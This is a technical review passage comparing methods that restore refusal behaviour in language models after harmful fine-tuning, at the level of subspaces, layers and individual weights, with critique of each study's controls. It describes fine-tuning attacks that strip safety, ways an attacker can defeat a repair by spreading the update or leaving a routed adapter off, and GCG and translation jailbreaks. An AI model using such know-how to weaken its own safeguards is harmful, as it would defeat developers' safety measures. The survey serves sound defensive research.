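A few directions might be enough to restore safety, partly because they hold most of the repair gradient. In their study of one-example repair, Zhang and colleagues split the gradient of their refusal example by SVD and found that the 20 largest directions held 86% to 95% of its energy, depending on the model. A repair that used only those 20 directions restored safety to its level before harmful fine-tuning.

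However, the concentration of energy is weak evidence about safety. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term contributes at most one direction, so a 30-token example can't produce more than 30 directions, whatever its content. The gradient of a single general refusal also overlapped strongly with the average gradient over the whole safety set (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means the same subspace), which is more informative. Different refusals seem to push the model in similar directions, which would explain why one example can replace many. Gradients from equally short harmless answers would show whether this is specific to refusals.

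### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a correction along just one direction. Their method, SPECTRA, uses a refusal direction $r$, which is the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Each layer and token position gives a candidate for $r$. A good candidate makes the model refuse harmful prompts less often when it is removed from the hidden state, and makes the model refuse harmless prompts when it is added.

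SPECTRA takes this direction from the original aligned model and writes it into the attention-output and feed-forward matrices of one layer of the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\,r^\top \Pi\, W$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is a projection onto the main directions of $W$'s output on harmful prompts, much as in LSSF. For an output $h$ of the original matrix, the new output is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\, r$$

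Suppose $\Pi$ is the projection onto (1, 1) from the earlier example, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and $\alpha=0.1$. An output of (3, 1) projects to (2, 2), so the repair adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the refusal direction and the output becomes (3.2, 1). An output of (1, −1) projects to zero and doesn't change. Ideally, harmful prompts produce outputs like the first and harmless prompts produce outputs like the second, so the repair strengthens refusal only for harmful prompts.

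The formula amplifies the component of the projected output that already lies along $r$. If that component is zero, the edit has no effect, and if it is negative, the edit pushes the model further from refusal. SPECTRA therefore works only if fine-tuning has weakened the refusal signal without destroying or reversing it.

Measurements in a medical version of Llama 2 are consistent with this. At layer 13, the fine-tuned model's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than the original's. Changes to that layer's own weights caused almost none of the drop. The layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers, so the repair compensates for damage elsewhere in the model.

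Chhabra and colleagues tested five publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the ASR before and after repair. GCG is an attack that adds an optimized string of text to a harmful prompt.

| Model | Ordinary harmful prompts | Harmful prompts from its field | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
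| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

Four of the five models already refused nearly all ordinary harmful prompts, so they had little general refusal to restore. Gemma 2 for finance is the main exception, and its repair worked very well. The gains on specialist prompts are still valuable because the method used no safety data from those fields. However, Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the strength of the repair and the size of the subspace for each model.

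Utility changed little in most cases, although the Gemma finance model lost five points on BoolQ. On 1,000 Alpaca instructions, the false refusal rate changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. That rules out widespread refusal of everyday requests, but the Alpaca instructions are a weak test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful requests.

It is less clear that the subspace improves safety. In the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues also tried the edit without $\Pi$, applying it to the full matrix. The ASR under GCG was 4%, compared with 6% for the low-rank version. The choice of layer mattered more. The same full-matrix edit left an ASR of 20% when they applied it at the layer where they had found the refusal direction in the original model, instead of the layer where they had found it in the fine-tuned model.

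### Removing the largest or the smallest directions

A repair can remove some of the fine-tuning update's singular directions without any safety data. Lee and colleagues attacked four models from the Llama, Tulu, OLMo and Qwen families with a short LoRA run that trained only the attention matrices on up to 100 harmful examples. They then removed the two largest directions from each matrix. Refusal returned to between 76% and 100% wherever the attack had succeeded. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%.

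That control is weaker than it seems because Lee and colleagues didn't match the amount of energy removed. In comparable runs on 100 harmful examples, the largest two directions held nearly 70% of the update's energy, whereas two directions chosen at random from the 16 in the update would hold 12.5% on average. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing these particular directions from that of removing most of the update.

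Across three of the four models, the repaired versions refused 0.8% of the prompts in XSTest, which tests for over-refusal with safe requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3.5% for the originals. Refusal on two further benchmarks of harmful prompts returned to about 81%, below the original 88% and 94%.

However, the repair is sensitive to how the model was trained. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored refusal to 99% of its original level under the initial training setup. That figure fell to 74% when LoRA also covered the feed-forward matrices, and to 35% when training was then extended from three epochs to eight. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, but an attacker can defeat it completely by spreading the update over more directions.

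As training lengthened from one to eight epochs, the share of the update's energy in its two largest directions rose from 50% to 61%, which should have made the repair easier. But the update also became more than three times as large. By a rough calculation from the averages, the part left after removal tripled in size and may have been enough to suppress refusal by itself.

The effect on utility depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues trained nine models on 100 examples each, of which 5% to 35% were harmful and the rest came from Alpaca. Removing four directions restored refusal to 98–100% in all nine, though one or two were enough in most. When the researchers removed only as many as each model needed, the models kept 98% of their gain in the probability of the reference answers but only 28% of their gain in ROUGE-L. A user would notice the loss in ROUGE-L, because it measures how closely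 the text a model writes matches those answers.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, do the reverse by keeping the largest directions of the update and removing the rest. They treat the update as a few strong directions that contain the new skill, plus noise that accumulates during training and damages other abilities. They use random-matrix theory to predict how large the singular values of pure noise can be, and set every singular value below that cutoff to zero. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value.

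Abro and Tahir designed the cut to recover lost general abilities and used no safety data. They applied it to Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B after full fine-tuning on harmless tasks. In the six models they tested for safety, the cut moved most measures back toward their original values:

- Refusal of harmful prompts had fallen in four models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The repair recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss.
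- In a Qwen model trained on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, over-refusal had risen from 2.8% to 15.6%. The repair lowered it to 4.0%.
- In a Qwen model trained on medical questions, refusal had risen from 95% to 99.5%. The repair lowered it to 91.5%, which is worse than before fine-tuning.

Abro and Tahir take the recovery as support for their noise model. But removing part of an update usually moves a model back toward the original, which alone could correct both too little and too much refusal. They tested safety only on the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. Without also testing a model whose whole update was shrunk equally, they can't tell whether the repair removed noise or partly reversed the fine-tuning. The damage was also mild, and none of the six models had trained on harmful data.

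The training data partly explain why removing either the largest or the smallest directions can restore refusal. Harmful examples teach compliance directly, so the largest directions may contain it, whereas after training on a harmless task they mostly contain that task. But Lee and colleagues' mixed models were trained mainly on harmless data, and removing the largest directions still restored their refusal.

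The training method must matter too. A rank-16 LoRA update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,080 singular values equal to zero, so the median and the cutoff are both zero, and Abro and Tahir's cut would leave the update unchanged. A direction's size within the update therefore doesn't reliably indicate its effect on safety.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Besides claiming that their repair works, Zhou and colleagues describe the safety subspace as stable during fine-tuning and isolated from the model's general capabilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and didn't find one.

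They built candidates from the difference between each aligned model and its base model, keeping the top $k$ singular directions. Because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, they built a second set from base models they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, or on a mixture that was 20% harmful examples.

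For each update, they computed the energy-kept ratio, the share of its energy that lies in the candidate subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k=\frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

For the update in the two-by-two example and the direction (1, 1), this ratio is 16/20, or 80%. For both mathematics and harmful updates, the ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions, just as it did for random subspaces. If harmful training mainly disturbed safety directions, a harmful update should have unusually high energy in those directions.

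The top directions affected both good and bad behavior more than random directions with the same energy did. Compared with keeping a random part of an update, keeping only the part along the top directions usually gave higher accuracy for a mathematics update and gave more harmful answers for a harmful one. With three-quarters of the directions, Llama 3.2 1B had a harmful score of 3.66, compared with 3.56 for a random subspace.

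The mixed data are closest to a real repair. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and harmful score after Ponkshe and colleagues kept half the directions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Top alignment directions kept | Random directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 60% / 2.16 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 73% / 1.99 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 |
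| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 1.96 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 |

In all three models, the part of an update along the alignment directions was more harmful than a random part, contrary to Safe LoRA's assumption that it is the safer part. Removing the alignment directions didn't work either, because harmfulness fell about as fast as with random removal and accuracy fell faster.

These results conflict with the matched control by Lee and colleagues, in which projection restored more refusal than shrinking. The differences in the table are only about 0.1 on a five-point scale, and the fine-tuned Qwen models were still fairly safe, leaving little harm to remove. Lee and colleagues tested only one model, on 50 prompts per run. Their variant of Safe LoRA also weights directions by their importance in $V$ instead of keeping or dropping each one. Either difference could explain the conflict. The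 two results also don't support the existence of a subspace that serves only safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly. They took the main directions of two updates, as orthonormal bases $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions, and measured their overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

Overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, the updates from harmful training and alignment should overlap most, since they change safety in opposite ways. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most. These updates seem to share directions that are useful for learning in general.

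Applying the same method to hidden states showed that harmful and mathematics prompts also share subspaces. This is consistent with the linear probes, which separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. If harmful prompts sit at +1 on a line and harmless ones at −1, their subspaces overlap completely, but a probe can still tell them apart by sign. The overlap test is therefore weak evidence for or against SPECTRA, which needs only a direction along which the two groups differ on average.

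Ponkshe and colleagues' work also doesn't test LSSF directly. They took their subspaces from differences between weights and used them to filter the fine-tuning update. Zhou and colleagues take theirs from the aligned model's activity on harmful prompts and use them to filter a separate correction, which they add to the model. Zhou and colleagues' claim that the subspace is isolated from general capabilities now looks doubtful, but their repair doesn't depend on that claim.

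A filter like Safe LoRA needs a nearly separate subspace for safety, because it keeps or discards everything along a direction, useful or not. An added correction can work in a shared subspace because it has a sign and a size. For example, if safety and mathematics both depend on the direction (1, 1), a small push along it may restore refusal without changing many answers in mathematics. But another task may depend more heavily on the same directions, so a repair that leaves topic classification intact could still damage that task.

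## Restoring safety in selected layers

A layer is a simpler unit to edit than a subspace. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so researchers can test them one at a time, and anyone with the original model can copy a whole layer back from it. Choosing which layers to restore is difficult. Researchers have compared hidden states, scaled the weights of individual layers, and copied hidden states from an undamaged model into a damaged one. These methods measure different things, and a layer that stands out in one doesn't necessarily need repair.

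### Where harmful requests start to look different

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that an aligned model uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They studied four chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3 families.

The researchers first compared hidden states at the last position of the prompt, which draw on everything before it. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the states for two harmless prompts, and between those for a harmless and a harmful prompt. Gahyun Baek's seminar presentation on the paper describes a clear gap between the two kinds of pair in the middle layers of the chat models. The base models lacked this gap, which suggests that alignment training produces it, though Phi-3 has no public base model to compare.

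Linear probes by Lee and colleagues separated harmful from harmless prompts well even in base models. A probe can do this even when the hidden states have high cosine similarity, because it can rely on one small difference, while cosine similarity compares the whole states. For example, the states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe that uses only the second number separates them perfectly. Alignment may therefore amplify a difference that already exists in the base model.

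The gap gives only a rough location, so Li, Yao and colleagues refined it by scaling weights:

1. They start with a band of layers around the gap, multiply its weights by a factor above 1, and count how many harmless but alarming questions the model refuses, such as how to kill a computer process.
2. They extend the band by one layer and count again.
3. If refusals rise, they treat the new layer as part of the safety region. If refusals fall, they assume that the new layer has little to do with safety and dilutes the effect of the others.

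Over-refusal is a sensitive measure here because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful prompt can't refuse many more. The search selected layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B, 6–11 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. These bands cover 16% to 33% of each model's layers. The search can only find one continuous band, so it would miss a safety region scattered across distant layers.

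Li, Yao and colleagues used the bands to prevent damage rather than repair it. Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), keeps the weights in the safety layers fixed during fine-tuning and trains the rest. They report that it preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation. The method helps only someone who controls the fine-tuning, such as a company that offers it as a service.

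Accounts differ on what they tested. Baek lists openly harmful training data, while Lee and colleagues say the tests covered only ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. When Lee and colleagues froze the same bands and trained the models on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates fell to 19% or less in all four.

### A score with a sign

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, also scale weights and count refusals of harmless prompts, but they scale one layer at a time and allow for layers that suppress refusal. For each layer $l$, they count refusals after multiplying its weights by $1+\alpha$, which gives $c_l^+$, and by $1-\alpha$, which gives $c_l^-$. The layer's score is

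$$\kappa_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a model refuses 60 prompts when a layer is 20% stronger and 20 when it is 20% weaker. The layer's score is the difference, 40, divided by 0.2, which is +200. A negative score means that strengthening the layer reduces refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, counting from layer 0, layer 13 has the highest score, +200, and layer 12 has the lowest, −185. Most layers score close to zero.

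The score has three weaknesses. It takes the maximum across two strengths, so it understates negative effects. For example, a layer with values of −100 at one strength and −250 at the other scores −100. A layer's matrices also act one after another, so strengthening each by 20% can severely disturb the layer by increasing the output of its feed-forward block by roughly 70%. Finally, the phrase search counts any answer containing "it is not" or "it's important to" as a refusal, although both phrases are common in helpful answers.

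### Retraining two layers

SLDR (Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing) computes the scores on the original model. After fine-tuning, it trains a small LoRA adapter on only the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The adapter is meant to reinforce the layer that supports refusal and correct the one that suppresses it.

In the main experiments, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 900 movie-review phrases, labeled as positive or negative, and 100 harmful examples. SLDR lowered the share of unsafe answers from 11.4% to 0.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 0.1% in Mistral-7B. The damage to Llama was mild by the standards of other studies. Even when it was trained only on 1,000 harmful examples, just 36.7% of its answers were unsafe. But SLDR also worked after full fine-tuning, where 1.1% of answers remained unsafe, compared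 with about half under two rival defenses.

To test the choice of layers, they trained the adapter in different places. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest-scoring layer | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring layer | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers, without these two | 0.9% | 0.2% |

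In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training one of the two chosen layers alone worked at least as well as training both in each model. This contradicts their conclusion that training both is essential. Training the other layers also worked almost perfectly in Mistral, the only one of the two models with serious damage. The chosen pair beat the other layers by seven answers per thousand in Qwen and one per thousand in Mistral.

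The ablation shows that editing a single layer can be enough to restore refusal, which is impressive for so small an edit. But it doesn't show that the score picks better layers than chance would. The comparison seems to use all the other layers together, so we don't know how well one or two randomly chosen layers would do, though that would be easy to test. I suspect many choices would work, since training the whole model on a few safety examples also restored refusal.

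### What routing hides about utility

SLDR uses the repaired layers only when a prompt's hidden state is more similar, on average, to those of known harmful prompts than to those of known harmless ones. Otherwise, the adapter stays off and the damaged model answers.

This explains why task accuracy barely changed. Llama scored 92.43% on movie reviews both with no defense and with SLDR, because harmless test questions go to the unrepaired model. The identical scores show that the routing works on movie reviews, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a two-layer edit preserves utility.

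Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran a separate, more informative comparison with and without routing, using Llama models trained on 1,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Task | Accuracy with routing | Accuracy with adapter always on |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| News topics | 84.3% | 72.7% |

Editing only two of 32 layers still affected harmless work, lowering accuracy on news topics by 11.6 points. Over-refusal probably explains part of this loss. When the researchers tested the router on a Llama model trained on movie reviews, they lowered the threshold until every news prompt went through the adapter, and the model refused 14.5% of those prompts.

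With the normal threshold, the router separated news prompts from harmful requests perfectly. This was an easy test because news articles look nothing like requests for help with a crime. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues didn't test the router on harmless questions that sound harmful, where over-refusal is most likely. SLDR barely reduced unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests. For requests translated into Zulu, the share of unsafe answers was 61.5% with SLDR and 66.8% without it. For jailbreak prompts collected from social media, it was 15.5% with SLDR and 18.2% without it.

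A company can enforce routing on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the adapter off and use the damaged model.

### Copying clean states into a damaged model

Both scaling methods examine an undamaged model. Lee and colleagues instead compared each damaged model with its undamaged original, using a form of activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another. They ran both models on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the damaged model's entire hidden state with the original's, first for the whole prompt and then for each token of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers produced the next token, which was then given to both models. Lee and colleagues call this lockstep patching.

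Lee and colleagues repeated the test at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples, copying the state at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%. Refusal reached 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18, where it was close to the clean model's rate. They define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where refusal reaches at least half the rate they get by copying the state at the last layer.

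| Model | Layers in model | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15, 15, 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15, 15, 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19, 19, 19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31, 31, 31 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36, 40, 40 |

The runs agree partly because the measurement was coarse. Lee and colleagues tested every third layer in the 32-layer models and every fourth or fifth in the larger ones, so a transition recorded at layer 15 could have occurred at 13 or 14. The transition depth also depends on the damage, so it isn't a fixed property of the original model. In a separate set of Llama runs, it averaged 12 after five harmful examples and 17 after 100. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that removed refusal.

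Copying a large foreign state into a model might cause refusals simply by disrupting it, so the controls matter. Copying the damaged model's own state back into it changed nothing. Lee and colleagues also copied clean states from other prompts into Llama:

| Source of the clean state | Refusal, layer 18 | Refusal, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful prompt | 90–95% | 93–95% |
| A different harmful prompt | 47–55% | 90–95% |
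| A harmless prompt | 0–7% | 0% |

A clean state from a harmless prompt almost never caused refusal, which rules out disruption as the main explanation. At layer 18, the state also had to match the request to have its full effect. By layer 27, a clean state from any harmful prompt was enough, perhaps because that state already determines that the answer will begin with a refusal.

Lee and colleagues also tried restoring only the single direction that accounts for most of the difference between clean and damaged states. In one Llama model, this brought refusal to 35% at layer 18, compared with 90% for the full state. At layer 26, refusal reached only 3%, compared with 95%. In OLMo-2-13B, restoring one direction at layer 22 produced complete recovery. So a single-direction repair like SPECTRA may work much better on some harmfully trained models than on others.

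### How far the methods agree

Llama 3 is the only model family on which all three approaches were tested. SLDR and lockstep patching have one test model in common, Llama-3.1-8B, while Li, Yao and colleagues used its predecessor, which has the same number of layers.

| Approach | Model | Layers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layers | Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | Where prompts diverge and where scaling a band increases over-refusal |
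| SLDR | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 and 13 | Where scaling one layer changes refusal most, in either direction |
| Lockstep patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | How far up the clean computation must reach before refusal returns |

All three point to the middle of the network, but they differ on details that matter for an edit. Layer 12 belongs to the band that Li, Yao and colleagues consider responsible for safety, whereas in SLDR it is the layer that suppresses refusal most. This might be because the two models differ, or because scaling a band differs from scaling one layer. Other measures differ more. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues scored the layers of Llama-3.1-8B with statistics from three other defenses. None shared more than two of its top five layers with SLDR, and one ranked layers 0 to 4 highest.

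### Information in a layer and damage to its weights

Layers 0 to 15 together compute the hidden state at layer 15. Copying in the clean version at every step therefore has the same effect as restoring the original weights of all 16 layers and leaving layers 16 to 31 damaged. This means the transition depth does not show where the damage is. Although the copying changes only one layer's hidden state, it is equivalent to restoring half the model, which could also remove much of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

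The jump between layers 12 and 15 narrows the search. When layers 0 to 12 have clean weights, the damage above them is still enough to suppress refusal, but it no longer is when layers 13 to 15 are clean too. So the changes in those three layers determine whether the model refuses when everything below them is clean. They may not determine it when the lower layers are still damaged, and in that case restoring only those three layers would fail.

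A layer can also carry a weakened signal even though its own weights are fine, as layer 13 did in Chhabra and colleagues' medical Llama 2 model. Scaling can't reveal such cases when it uses only the undamaged model, because it shows which layers influence refusal rather than which ones fine-tuning has harmed.

Training a healthy layer can compensate for damage elsewhere, so a repair doesn't have to target the damaged weights. But undoing the damage requires knowing which layers contain it. SPLoRA, a method from Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), comes closer to undoing it by removing the LoRA updates from layers where they weaken safety, which returns those layers to their original weights. They report that this improves safety while preserving performance. To test the transition depth directly, researchers could remove the updates from either layers 13 to 15 of a damaged Llama model or three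 random layers, and compare the effects on refusal and task accuracy.

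## Restoring safety in selected neurons and individual weights

Resetting a layer to its original weights also discards whatever the model learned there during fine-tuning. Editing only selected neurons or weights should lose less of it. Some methods reset, transplant, project or delete the selected weights. Others freeze the rest of the model and train the selected neurons on safety examples.

### Resetting weights to their original values

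The most literal repair copies some weights back from the original model. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, choose these weights by their effect on the model's internal response to harmful prompts:

1. They run 256 harmful prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model. For each model, they average the hidden states at the last token, two-thirds of the way up the network.
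2. They use the negative cosine similarity between the two averages as a loss and compute its gradient for every weight up to that layer.
3. They mark each weight whose return to its original value should reduce the loss. Among the marked weights, they reset those with the largest gradients, 0.2% in each round.
4. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, which resets at most 4% of the weights.

For a weight with original value $w$, fine-tuned value $w_f$ and gradient $g$, the condition in step 3 is

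$$g\,(w_f-w)>0$$

Suppose fine-tuning lowered a weight from 0.80 to 0.65, so that $w_f-w=-0.15$. If the gradient is −2, the loss falls as the weight rises. The product is +0.30, so the weight is a candidate for resetting. If the gradient is +2, the product is negative and the weight keeps its new value. RESTA doesn't distinguish damage from useful learning, but this method uses the gradient to estimate which occurred at each weight.

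The rule doesn't account for the fine-tuned task, so Yang and colleagues added a rollback. If performance on the task has fallen by more than 5% after five trial rounds, they start again and undo 20% of the resets in every round, choosing those that most disturb the model's average hidden state on task examples. After the trial, they stop resetting as soon as the drop exceeds 5%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers may have no test data for a customer's task, and without it the company can use neither safeguard.

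Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 models, one for each combination of five chat models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful training data. The average share of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. Only nine models needed the rollback. In models trained only on 100 harmful examples, the method reduced harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, from 69.3% to 1.3%.

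Some individual results were weaker than the averages. One Mistral model, trained on 1,500 harmful examples mixed with a toxicity-detection task, still answered 47% of the HEx-PHI requests after repair, compared with 35.5% before any fine-tuning. In the Mistral model trained only on harmful examples, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.2% to 38.1% after fine-tuning and then to 34.7% after repair, although Yang and colleagues describe general ability as almost identical to the original.

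Yang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, although their measurements suggest it is a risk. In all five model families, the repair moved the average hidden state on harmless prompts closer to the original model's average on harmful ones than it had been before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-13B, the cosine similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.94. They use this shift to explain why some repaired models refuse harmful prompts that the originals answered, but it could equally make the models refuse harmless ones.

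They also varied the share of weights reset in each round. The models in this test were trained to recognize AI-written abstracts, and their training data included 1,500 harmful examples. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Weights reset per round | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 96.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 95.0 |
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 93.1 |
| 0.4% | 2.3% | 93.8 |

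Yang and colleagues conclude that resetting more weights improves safety but lowers task performance, though the averages support this only weakly. The smallest resets restored nearly as much safety as the largest and preserved the most task performance, which favors small edits, at least on this task. But nobody reset an equal number of random weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributes.

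### Transplanting weights from a safer model

In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace weights with values from a model they have made safer than the original, instead of returning the weights to their original values. The method, Neuron-Level Safety Realignment, needs no further training once that reference model exists.

1. Build the reference model. Yi and colleagues begin with the base version of Llama-3-8B and use LoRA to train it on 2,000 harmless answers, which gives the LoRA weights $W_0$. They then train it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, which gives the aligned weights $W_a$. The reference model goes further in the same direction:

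$$W_e=W_a+\beta\,(W_a-W_0),\qquad \beta=0.9$$

2. Score the weights. They run safety examples through the reference model and use SVD to find the main directions, $U$, in the output of each LoRA matrix. Projecting the matrix onto these directions gives $\hat W=UU^\top W$. A weight's score is the absolute value of its entry in $\hat W$, and the 20% with the highest scores form the safety region.

3. Compare the safety regions. For each layer $j$, they calculate the cosine similarity between the region's weights in the reference model, $W'_{e,j}$, and in the fine-tuned model, $W'_{t,j}$:

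$$S_j=\frac{\langle W'_{e,j},W'_{t,j}\rangle_F}{\lVert W'_{e,j}\rVert_F\,\lVert W'_{t,j}\rVert_F}$$

4. Choose the layers. A low similarity suggests damage, so they rank the layers by similarity and draw at random which to repair, with better odds for layers with low similarity. Each layer has at least a 50% chance of being left alone.

5. Transplant the weights. In the chosen layers, they overwrite the safety region with the reference model's values and keep all other weights.

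For example, if a weight is 0.10 after the first stage of training and 0.14 after the second, its reference value is 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.176. The transplant is therefore designed to overshoot the aligned model's weights.

Despite its name, the method selects single entries in the LoRA matrices, not neurons. Changing one entry can still affect many weights in the full matrix. In the small LoRA example, the update was the product of the column (0.1, 0, 0.2) and the row (0, 1, 1). Changing the middle entry of the row from 1 to 2 changes a whole column of the update, from (0.1, 0, 0.2) to (0.2, 0, 0.4). Editing about a tenth of the LoRA weights, roughly what the default settings do, can therefore alter a much larger share of the full matrices.

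Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 1,000 movie-review examples, 1% to 30% of which were harmful. NLSR lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 61.1% to 22.8% and left task accuracy at about 95%. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the share fell from 53.1% to 18.4% in Mistral-7B and from 56.3% to 36.4% in Qwen2-7B. These improvements are large, but the repaired models were still far from safe. Yi and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

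Their comparison of selection methods is especially useful because it includes random weights. Every repair in this table transplanted weights into the Llama model trained on 5% harmful data. Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, while SNIP multiplies the weight by its gradient.

| How the weights were chosen | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
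| No transplant | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| At random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| SNIP | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| NLSR | 20.4% | 96.2% |

The choice of weights matters, since transplanting random weights achieved only 29% of NLSR's improvement. Yi and colleagues attribute that 29% to safety weights that the random selection happened to include. A random 20% of the weights would contain about a fifth of the safety region, so their explanation accounts for most of the 29% if the benefit is proportional to the number of safety weights transplanted. They describe the random result as an increase in harm, but their figures show a decrease.

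The overshoot matters as well. Yi and colleagues repeated the repair with the aligned model's ordinary weights instead of the amplified ones:

| Fine-tuned task | No repair | Ordinary aligned weights | Amplified weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 55.7% | 44.4% | 29.9% |
| School mathematics | 53.2% | 41.5% | 25.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from the amplification. Restoring the selected weights to their values before fine-tuning, the usual meaning of "repair", left over 40% of answers unsafe. In the main results for the same two tasks, at what appear to be the same settings, the figures with amplified weights are 19.7% and 15.4%. Yi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

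The quality of the reference model also limits NLSR. When the starting model had learned from harmless answers alone, without preference training, NLSR lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

Smaller edits also restored less safety. As Yi and colleagues transplanted fewer weights, harmful answers became more common, but task accuracy rose. Editing the safety region in layers 8 to 11 reduced harm the most but substantially lowered accuracy on news topics. The weights in those layers that matter most for safety evidently affect task accuracy too.

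### Projecting selected neurons

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, combine a search for neurons with a projection much like Safe LoRA's. They first give each neuron $j$ a score for harmful prompts:

$$C_j^{\text{harm}}=\Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big)\,\bar o_j$$

Here $\sum_i W_{ij}$ is the sum of the neuron's input weights and $\bar o_j$ is its average activation on harmful prompts. They compute the same score for harmless prompts and keep the neurons that rank near the top for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama, where the aligned model begins to separate the two kinds of prompt more sharply than the base model, they loosen the threshold to select more neurons.

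For the selected neurons, they then multiply the LoRA weights by nearly the same matrix as in Safe LoRA's faster version.

The score is a crude measure of importance because positive and negative weights cancel. A neuron with input weights of 5 and −5 scores zero no matter how active it is, but one with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 scores above zero whenever its average activation is positive.

Even so, the repair made the answers less harmful. In models trained on Alpaca, it changed 5.38% of the parameters in a Llama 3 model and 4.67% in Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's average harm rating over 100 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 2.94 to 1.02 for Llama and from 2.28 to 1.37 for Qwen. An automated judge rated the repaired models' ordinary answers better than the unrepaired models' about 54.5% of the time, so there was no sign of lost helpfulness.

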